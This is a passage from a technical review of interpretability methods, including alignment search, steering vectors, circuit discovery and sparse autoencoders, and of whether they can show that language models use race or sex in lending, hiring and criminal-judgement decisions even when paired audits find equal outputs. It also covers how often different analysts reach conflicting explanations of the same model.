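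A direction that Makelov and colleagues learned from the main activation, which passes from layer to layer, did much better in the same check, keeping nearly all of its effect. They concluded that it faithfully represented the order of the names. Nguyen and Tan also worked with the main activation, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Discarding the unreadable part of that unit's direction left only 20% of its effect, so using the check would wrongly rule out that unit.

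That figure depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for swapping requires, it keeps the full effect. But so does the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Either way, the check can't identify the real pathway in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the real one. They think it is meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

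Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the disputed direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. In lending, a shift too small to change most decisions could still affect applicants close to the threshold.

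The dispute bears on masked use of race. Suppose two units both record race, and one lowers the score by exactly as much as the other raises it. Swapping only one of them changes the decision, which suggests that the model uses race and then cancels its effect. On rotated axes, the same activity is described by the units' sum and difference. The sum is a disconnected direction because it varies with race but does not affect the score, while the difference is a dormant direction because it can affect the score but is always zero. On this description, the model does not use race. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but think it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

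### Comparing a part with the whole

A learned direction can also exaggerate a real effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, at least approximately when the change is small. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect.

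In their example, an input changes an activation by $(1,\,0)$, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between $(1,\,0)$ and $(1,\,1)$ changes it by 1.207, because this swap also moves the second coordinate, which the input hadn't changed. Swapping the remaining part moves that coordinate back and changes the output by −0.207. The larger effect doesn't mean the direction represents the variable more accurately.

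Such excesses were very common in six small models, where alignment search with its usual training objective found directions with significantly more effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. That objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the true total effect, measured at the last activation before the output, and the effect of its directions was then typically within 3% of the true one. With the usual objective, the typical effect there was 1.6 to 3 times the true one, depending on the model. Their tasks covered grammar, sentiment and facts, but not decisions about people.

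Nguyen and Tan used the usual objective, so their subspaces could exaggerate the effect of names. Their accuracy score wouldn't reveal this, because it counts matching answers and doesn't measure how far the swap moved the model's preference. They also swapped the whole activation for comparison, but between applicants with different qualifications, so those swaps carried over much more than the effect of a name. A better comparison would use two applications that differ only in the name. If swapping the race subspace then moved the score further than swapping the whole activation, the auditor shouldn't report the larger figure as the effect of race. This comparison can't show whether a model masks its use of race, because swapping the whole activation has no effect in that case either.

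### When almost any hypothesis fits

Alignment search normally allows only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without this limit, any network can match any algorithm. If different inputs never produce the same activation, as the proof assumes, a sufficiently complicated translation can recognise each application individually and arrange the swap to give the predicted decision. Two analysts could therefore match the same lending model to different algorithms, one that uses race and one that uses only wealth.

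The proof shows that such a translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new applications. Testing on new applications therefore helps, but it isn't a complete defence, because Sutter and colleagues' matches with random networks also held up on new examples. One Pythia model began to learn a task at around step 3,000 of its training, yet a flexible translation matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Linear translations matched it almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

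It is unclear how much an auditor loses by using only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned the linearity assumption, but that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. This is some reassurance, but researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, and small networks trained on simple tasks do sometimes use nonlinear forms. An auditor who allows nonlinear translations should run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, and disregard any match that is just as good in the random copy.

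## Whether a model with equal outputs can still be said to use race or sex

Unlike activation patching, steering can move an activation any distance along a chosen direction. It can therefore also test how a model would respond if an application signalled race or sex more strongly than real ones do. Researchers have steered models that pass paired audits, and some have concluded that these models still depend on race or sex internally.

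### Turning steering into a score

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans use steering to measure how much a model's decisions depend on race or sex. They built one race vector for each model from texts in African American English and standard American English. For each text $x$, they calculated how much more strongly the model associated it with Black people than with white people:

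$$s_x=P_x(\text{Black})-P_x(\text{white})$$

This score runs from −1 to 1, and texts near zero count as neutral. The sign of the score sorts the other texts into two groups, and each group gets a weighted average:

$$a=\frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_0)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

Here $h_x$ is the activation for a text and $\bar h_0$ is the average activation for neutral texts. A text counts for more if the model associates it more strongly with one group. The race vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, after scaling each to length 1. The method comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans's earlier *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025), which found that in six of eight models, vectors built this way tracked the model's own guesses about gender more closely than plain differences between averages did.

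To test a decision, the auditor removes any explicit mention of race from the application and changes its activation to

$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda k\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1 and $\rho$ is the activation's position along it, relative to neutral texts. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ cancels whatever signal the application already carried. The auditor then adds a new signal of strength $\lambda$, using 11 values from −1 (towards white) to 1 (towards Black). The constant $k$ sets the scale, so that raising $\lambda$ by 1 moves the activation about as far as a rise of 1 in $s_x$ typically does.

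Finally, the auditor fits a straight line to the outputs and uses its slope as the sensitivity score. If a model convicts 50% of defendants at $\lambda=-1$, 60% at 0 and 70% at 1, the score is 10 percentage points.

### Small gaps and steep slopes

Cyberey and colleagues tried steering on four simulated decisions. Models judged defendants from a single quoted remark, rated 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks, decided on university admissions, and answered medical exam questions about patients. They also ran paired audits of the same models. In admissions and medicine, they found little bias with either method, so steering doesn't produce large scores on every task.

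The methods disagreed more about loans. Changing the applicant's stated sex changed Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of a "bad" rating by only 0.7 points, but the steering score was 5.1. Men did worse by both measures.

The largest disagreement was over convictions. Figures in the table are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean the model convicted more often when the signal was Black.

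| Model | Audit, dialect changed | Audit, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often in the paired audit, while its steering score was 19.7. Cyberey and colleagues take such cases as signs that a model depends on race in a way ordinary audits miss.

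However, the two figures measure different things. The audit measures the effect of the dialect differences that the texts contain, and the steering score measures the effect of a whole unit of $\lambda$. If dialect affected the verdict only through this vector, and in a straight line, the two would be related by

$$\text{audit gap}\approx\text{slope}\times\text{average difference in }\lambda\text{ between the two sets of texts}$$

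For Saul-7B, the results would agree if the two sets of texts were about 0.15 of a unit apart (2.9/19.7). This is plausible, because Cyberey and colleagues noticed that models often associated a text with a different group from its label. Saul-7B could be very sensitive to a signal that is barely present in the texts, in which case the audit measured the effect of these texts correctly.

This explanation doesn't work for the other three models, because their audit gaps and steering scores have opposite signs. The audit gaps are small enough that chance might explain their signs. If it doesn't, either dialect also affects the verdict in a way that the vector doesn't capture, or the vector contains something besides dialect.

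### Whether the vector represents race

The identity vector in the table comes from texts in which people wrote as members of their own racial group or imagined belonging to another. For three models, it gave nearly the same scores as the dialect vector. For Saul-7B, it gave 4.6 instead of 19.7, so the most striking number in the study shrinks by about three-quarters when the auditor builds the vector from other texts. Cyberey and colleagues point out that Saul-7B's two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains much of the difference.

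Stating race outright reversed the result. When the prompt described the speaker as Black instead of white, all four models convicted less often, by 6 to 15 points. If the vectors represented race in general, stating that someone is Black should have the same effect as steering towards Black. One possible explanation is that the vectors capture only inferred race, which Hu and colleagues found models represent differently from stated race. Training against overt bias may also make models more lenient when a prompt names a race.

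The sign of a steering effect can also be misleading. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some directions in attention head outputs identify a concept well but suppress it when researchers add them to a model's activations. Adding a direction that detects Black writers therefore may not make a model behave as if the writer were Black.

A vector built from dialect may also encode register, meaning how formal or casual a text is. A tweet in African American English and its standard translation can differ in slang and spelling as well as in what they suggest about race. If a model is more likely to convict people who sound casual or uneducated, steering along the vector would raise convictions even if race played no part. Weighting the texts by the model's predictions of race helps only partly, because the model may base those predictions on register. *LLMs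 Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to change which dialect models tended to write in, which shows that a steering vector can encode the form of language.

Some evidence counts against a purely stylistic explanation. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a preprint by Hofmann and colleagues, Indian English didn't evoke the stereotypes that African American English did. Appalachian English partly did, but it shares features such as "ain't" with African American English. "Finna", which is characteristic of African American English, evoked stereotypes about twice as strongly as the similar "fixin to". These results suggest that models react to more than nonstandard English, but because the tests measured outputs, they don't show what Cyberey and colleagues' vector contains. An auditor could build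 another vector from Appalachian English and see whether it raises convictions as much.

A "race" vector could also be the kind of artefact that *Parasite Features* describes, combining a signal of race, which the model does not use, with a signal of bad character, which it does. A vector built from averages contains the character signal only if the two sets of texts differ in that signal, but this could easily happen with tweets.

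### Checking steering against names

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether their results for sex and credit reflected real behaviour by adding first names to the loan applications. They measured how feminine each name was by how often parents gave it to girls, according to US birth records. The more feminine the name, the further the model's activation lay towards the feminine end of the vector, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. More feminine names also lowered the rate of "bad" ratings, as expected from the steering results.

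With only names that parents gave to one sex, Llama-3.1-8B's gap grew from 0.7 points to 4.3, near the steering score of 5.1. For the finance model Fin-Llama3, both steering and the names suggested that it treated men worse, although it had rated women worse when the application stated the applicant's sex. Llama's gap may be close to its steering score partly by luck, because the masculine and feminine names needn't be exactly one unit of $\lambda$ apart. Including names that were at least 90% one sex cut Llama's gap to 1.3 points, so the large gap depends on a narrow set of names that may differ in other ways, such as how common they are.

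Still, this is the best evidence in the study that steering can find something useful, because steering predicted a difference that the first audit had missed and a second audit then found. Llama's outputs were therefore not equal. They had looked equal because the first audit tested only the words "female" and "male".

The researchers also checked whether steering changed how the models used the rest of the application. They calculated how much of the variation in each model's ratings each financial detail explained by itself. For Llama, credit history explained 33% without any signal of sex and 34% under steering. Among each model's five most important details, steering changed no share by more than one percentage point, while adding names changed some by up to seven. This suggests that the vector for sex largely did not affect how the models used the financial details. The conviction task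 allows no comparable test for register, because the quoted remark is the only evidence and its dialect and tone occur together.

### Equal approval rates in mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, a preliminary draft, is a clearer case of equal outputs. Gemma-3-12B's approval rates for the two sets of names differed by only 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.7 points in favour of White-associated ones. The firmness of the model's decisions didn't differ significantly either.

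The difference between the two groups' activations was about 1% of the activations' size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations themselves. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this growth as the model amplifying a demographic signal. The difference then fell in length from about 1,200 to about 8 in the final layer. They interpret this drop as a fail-safe that suppresses race, but language models usually rescale their activations just before producing an answer, and that step alone could cause such a drop.

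Adding the race direction at layers 18 to 24 reversed nearly all the tested approvals for White-associated names, but far fewer decisions changed under the other combinations of name, decision and direction. In particular, moving refused applications with Black-associated names towards the White average produced few approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias that works in one direction.

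Counting changed decisions can exaggerate such an asymmetry. Suppose approved applications score 1 point above the threshold and refused ones 4 points below. Lowering every score by 2 points would then reverse every approval, but raising every score by 2 points would reverse no refusals. The model refused nearly three-quarters of applications, so many may have scored far below the threshold. Comparing changes in the score would avoid this problem.

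The direction of the push seems to matter, as well as the distance from the threshold. If a large push made the model refuse applications simply by damaging it, moving approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average should also have produced many refusals, but the effect there was weaker.

The pattern didn't carry over to other models. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B both treated the two groups equally. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering changed decisions most often for Black-associated names, and it worked at later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two permitted answers together had less than half the probability at the layers where steering had an effect, so the model was no longer giving coherent answers.

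Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race with sparse autoencoders at four of Gemma's layers. After controlling for the financial details, they ranked features by how strongly each differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, but none of the top features had an obvious connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) did find a feature for "Black" when models read clinical notes. The feature also responded to gunshot wounds and imprisonment, and increasing it made a model more likely to predict that a patient would be belligerent. The failure to find a race feature in the mortgage applications is therefore weak evidence that Gemma doesn't represent race there.

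### From potent to used

The mortgage results show that race, or something closely linked to it, can strongly affect Gemma's output. They don't establish whether the model uses it without steering, because the experiments multiplied the average difference between the groups by factors from 5 to 40 and didn't test it at its natural size.

If the effect were proportional to strength, the natural difference would have a fortieth of the effect of the largest push. For example, if the largest push lowered an application's score by 8 points, an ordinary change of name would lower it by 0.2. The model would then be using race, but the name would change the decision only for applicants within 0.2 points of the threshold. If the effect appeared only above some strength that real names never reach, the model wouldn't be using race at all. Steering at strengths near 1 and measuring the score instead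 of the decision could help distinguish these possibilities.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much conclusions can depend on steering strength. They audited steering and related methods on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With a standard procedure, larger models in one family seemed easier to steer. But the same nominal strength changed the activation by 12% to 27% of its size, depending on the model. The trend disappeared when they set the strength as a fixed share of the activation's size and chose the layer using separate data. Correcting other parts of the procedure also removed it. The effect of steering rose with strength and then fell, as stronger steering degraded the model's output.

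They recommend giving every vector the same length before comparing them, and checking that random directions don't have the same effect. In the mortgage study's main control, vectors built from names within one racial group reversed far fewer approvals than the race vector did. But those vectors were much shorter, and the paper doesn't report rescaling them. When both are multiplied by 40, a short vector moves the activation less than a long one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the race vector worked better because it pointed towards race or because it was longer.

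Vector length also complicates another experiment in the study. The difference between the groups was longest in late layers, but adding it there had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann then added the late-layer vectors at layer 24 instead, and the vector from layer 46 reversed all the approvals when multiplied by only 10. They conclude that the late difference is a signal relevant to decisions and not just noise. However, if the layer 46 vector is four times as long as layer 24's own, multiplying it by 10 moves the activation as far as multiplying layer 24's by 40. The result is compatible with a meaningful signal, but it doesn't show that the signal becomes more potent in later layers.

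An unnaturally large intervention may also work through a part of the model that real applications never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often they mislead researchers. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions, which included adding up to five times the average difference between two groups.

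Many interventions produced the expected answer through the planted pathways. Standard measures of how far the altered activation lay from ordinary ones did little to identify these cases. The size of the push in the mortgage study is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof that the result is an artefact. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting each later neuron to the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. An effect that disappears under this restriction depended on unusual activity. The test worked well except when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

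In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity that the test could detect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention on a grammar task. Hidden pathways may be uncommon in practice, but nobody has run this test on mortgage decisions with steering as strong as Tripathy and Buckmann's. Researchers could also steer only through activations similar to those the model normally produces, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does.

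### Inferred competence as a step between

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied competence, a trait that a model might infer from race or sex, instead of steering race directly. A hiring model might estimate a candidate's competence from their name and then use that estimate to make its decision. To show this, a researcher has to establish that the name changes the estimate and that the estimate changes the decision.

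Fuentes and Mueller built a competence vector from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and contrasting statements by beginners. A person's competence score is the position of the model's activation along this vector. They gave three models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding details about the person such as "I'm a woman". Scores were higher when the person worked in a relevant occupation, as they should be.

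Scores also varied with details that shouldn't matter. Gemma-2-2B gave Black and White people higher scores than Asian and Hispanic people, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income people. The reading level of the models' answers varied with income but hardly with race or sex. Fuentes and Mueller take these internal differences as signs of implicit bias, but they also report no significant differences by race or sex in the same results, so the evidence for the first step is weak.

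The second step has more support. The models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, based on 111 résumés with different names. Steering activations towards competence raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering them away lowered it to 24.8%. Steering away from competence lowered Llama-3-8B's rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between demographic groups in any of the models.

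A vector can change a model's decisions under steering without explaining how the model normally makes them. Steering Llama towards competence made it hire more people, but the candidates it ordinarily rejected often had higher competence scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller found that it relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. A second vector, built from résumés that were relevant or irrelevant to the job, separated accepted from rejected candidates better than the competence vector did.

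Even if both steps hold, the combined effect can be small. If changing the name lowered the competence score by 0.1 units, and each unit changed the hiring rate by 5 percentage points, the name would change the rate by half a percentage point through this route. A study with 111 résumés could easily miss that. Another route could also cancel the effect by favouring the group whose names lower the score, which would be masked use of race. A researcher could test for an effect through the competence score by replacing only that score with the one the same résumé produces under another name, and checking whether the decision changes.

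When researchers try to remove bias, a model's internal differences can change without a matching change in its outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) used steering to make a recommendation system's internal states less sensitive to users' gender, but its recommendations to users of different genders didn't become correspondingly more alike. *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* describes the connection between internal bias and unfair outcomes as poorly understood, including in tasks such as credit scoring.

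### A risk or a wrong

One answer is that a latent dependence on race matters even when outputs are equal, because conditions change. An audit can show equal outputs only for the prompts and applications the auditor tried. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's description to a hiring prompt raised one model's racial gap from 2 points to 11, and Cyberey and colleagues found a larger gap between the sexes just by using names. Tripathy and Buckmann report that changed instructions or a little further training could make their mortgage model treat the groups unequally, though any model that can read names could probably learn to do so. A bank that knows race can affect its model's outputs has some reason to expect unequal treatment when it rewrites the prompt or receives a different kind of application.

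The other answer is that the model treated nobody differently. In 1,478 of the 1,500 mortgage pairs, the applicant would have received the same decision with the other name, and the remaining 22 were split almost evenly. No applicant experienced a reversal that required 40 times the natural difference. A part of the model doesn't meet the definition of proxy use if it would affect the output only under conditions that never occur.

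The second answer is right about the mortgage applications if race was merely potent. It would be wrong if the model masked its use of race, because race would then affect the computation even though the effects cancelled out. It would also be premature if some of the 22 differing decisions were due to race, since approving someone else doesn't help a person refused because of her name. Strong steering can't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to replace only the race signal with the value from the matching application, at several layers. If this raised the score at some layers and lowered it at others, that would suggest masking, although two analysts might still disagree about which part of the activation to replace.

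Suppose that Lakisha Washington's bank finds the same pattern as Tripathy and Buckmann, and that its model rejects her application under either name. The steering result is a reason for the bank to repeat its paired audit whenever it changes the prompt or the model, but it isn't evidence that she was rejected because of her race.

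## Whether two analysts would report the same mechanism

If Lakisha Washington sued the bank, each side could hire an analyst to examine the model. Both might be competent and honest and still choose different layers, texts and methods. If one reported that the model had used her race and the other that it hadn't, a judge would have little reason to believe either, unless someone could show that one set of choices was better.

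Analysts in other fields can also reach different results from the same data. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* describes 29 teams that used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine didn't. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players. Red cards were a clearly defined outcome, but analysts of a language model must also decide what counts as an inference about race.

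### Many explanations for one network

Analysts are most likely to disagree about exactly how a model produces its answer. Circuit discovery is a way to find the part of the model responsible. Components such as attention heads pass information to one another along connections. A program tests these connections, often with activation patching, and keeps those that affect the answer most, which are called a circuit.

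Several circuits can meet the same criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether two inputs differ. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. That is about 45,500 in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

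Larger networks allowed more explanations, while networks trained on up to four tasks at once allowed fewer. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the experiments don't show how many explanations it would allow.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit researchers find depends on their analysis as well as on the model, and that they seldom report how much their circuits vary.

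### One task, 15,840 analyses

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could supply part of that description. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections when analysed this way. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published work:

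- how to rank the connections
- what to put in place of a connection's normal signal
- which altered prompts to take replacement values from
- which metric to judge the circuit by
- how well the circuit must score
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Mahale's preregistered plan contained 18,480 combinations. One ranking method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit scored well enough, and the other 7,561 produced a finding. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was.

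The rate of disagreement is the chance that two combinations picked at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is 7,561 and $n_c$ is the number of combinations that led to claim $c$. The result was 73.2%, out of a maximum of 88.9% for nine different claims. The most common claim, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, made up 41.1% of the findings. The second most common, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, made up 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either circuit.

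Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if it predominates across the defensible analyses. A regulator that tolerates 20% disagreement would require 80% of those analyses to support the claim, about twice the share that the most common claim reached. Someone would still have to decide which analyses to count, though the regulator wouldn't have to decide which method is right. In Mahale's study, one of the four metrics almost always yielded a circuit, so it supplied 52% of the findings instead of a quarter. An analyst could also raise a claim's share by adding variants of a method that favours it.

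Mahale also tested whether agreeing on some of the choices would solve the problem.

| What the analysts agree on | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| How to replace a connection's signal | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| Leaving circuit size out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Leaving size out and comparing only circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

The metric mattered most of the seven choices, but standardising it still left most pairs in disagreement. Circuit size mattered more. The final disagreement rate of 27.1% is above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance, but it wouldn't necessarily fail the filing rule, because 27% of pairs would disagree even if 84% of analyses supported one claim and 16% supported another.

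Some of these analyses also deserve little weight. A third of the findings came from circuits with only ten connections. Accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and few analysts would rely on a circuit that gets half the answers wrong. With size left in the claim, 27.5% of pairs of equal size disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain some information. The study covers only one small, early model and one grammatical task. It didn't involve decisions about people, and a planned repeat on a second model had not yet been run.

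Different circuits may also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits extracted with common tokens had different connections from those extracted with rare ones. But the connections that seemed specific to one group also helped with the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

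Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits weren't interchangeable, because they didn't get the same examples right. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. Circuits that are right half the time are close to guessing, and guesses agree only by chance. Even two circuits that are each right 95% of the time might share a mechanism and fail on different examples only because the program removed different useful connections from each.

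### Whether race matters, and where

Washington's case depends on whether the model used her race against her, not on which layers were involved. Analysts who disagree about the circuit could still agree on the first question. For instance, all 45,500 explanations of Méloux and colleagues' network imply that its output depends on both inputs. Similarly, two analysts might swap the race state at different layers and both find that the decision changes, because the signal passes through both.

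That network had two known inputs, but analysts of a language model have to choose a direction to represent race. They can compare their choices by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested whether different sets of messages give the same direction for sentiment. They divided pairs of pleased and annoyed messages into two halves with no topics in common, and calculated a direction from each half. Across four models, the similarity between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages, so a successful probe doesn't show that another analyst using different messages would find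 the same direction. Each half contained only about 30 pairs, and directions calculated from larger samples would probably agree more closely.

Analysts can also agree on the wrong direction. In one of Said and colleagues' Yoruba tests, the two halves gave directions with a similarity of 0.94, but both almost exactly matched a direction for sentence length.

Directions are more stable when analysts draw repeated samples from one dataset. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that similarities between such directions were typically close to 1 at the best layer. But opposing analysts would probably collect their own texts, and two race vectors built from different texts gave Saul-7B steering scores of 19.7 and 4.6.

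Quite different directions can also have similar effects. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors built from the same examples with differently worded prompts. The vectors steered about equally well, although their similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If later layers don't use some direction, adding it to a steering vector leaves the output essentially unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

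Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to build vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. The similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The lowest similarity was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. They probably couldn't both have made the text more positive, so perhaps neither had much effect.

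If different directions change a lending decision equally, analysts may agree that the model can be steered, but they can't tell from the effect alone which direction represents race. They may also disagree about the effect on an individual applicant even if they agree about the average effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of samples opposite to the intended direction, even on the six datasets where it worked best. A race direction that lowers most applicants' scores might therefore raise Washington's score.

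Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features because training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B. Those that differed only in their starting numbers shared just 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. Features that almost always reappeared carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions. Features that almost never reappeared often responded to fragments of spelling.

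Feature stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, and almost none were when 256 could. An analyst who finds a race feature should therefore train the autoencoder several more times and check that the feature reappears.

Tests of inputs and outputs can also disagree. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice and signalled the user's race or gender in several ways. Different lists of names changed the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the changes caused by African American English correlated at only about 0.49 with those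 caused by other signals of the same race. The choice of signal sometimes determined whether Black or white users appeared to do better.

If one auditor varies names, another varies dialect, and their results differ, they have tested different things, and each can see exactly what the other changed in the text. It is harder for analysts who choose different directions for race in a model's activations to tell whether they have measured the same thing.

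### Reducing disagreement and measuring error

Larger samples reduce the disagreement that comes from chance, but they don't help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) emphasises this distinction.

Analysts can register their choices before seeing any results, which stops them from trying options until one gives the answer they want. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) describes a registered study of the geometry of a model's activations, in which the result was the opposite of the prediction. Karvonen and Marks instead ran an exploratory analysis, in which models with more race- and gender-related features seemed to show more bias in realistic hiring prompts. They drew no strong conclusion, partly because they had so many ways to analyse the data that they might have picked out a pattern. Registration binds only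 the analyst who registers, so in a lawsuit the two sides would ideally agree on one plan.

The analysts could also apply several methods to the same question. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Steering and swapping along the same dialect vector would both give misleading results if the vector represented casual language rather than dialect. A swap along a direction built from names, together with a paired audit, would be a better check.

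To find out how often a method is wrong, researchers need models whose workings they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases that more closely resemble discrimination in 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then questioned each model and tried to identify its bias.

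The agent did best on race and worst on age. Each of three tools for examining the models' internals improved its results on race, but steering the models towards honesty worsened its results on age. The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among the models biased by race, the internal tool that Wang and colleagues analysed most closely revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. An error rate measured on planted biases may therefore not apply to biases that a model picks up in ordinary training, a concern *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises.

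All 163 models had a planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag an unbiased model. This rate matters a great deal if few models use race. Suppose a method detects 90% of the lending models that use race and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If ten models in a hundred use race, the method correctly flags nine and wrongly flags another nine, so half of the models it flags don't use race.

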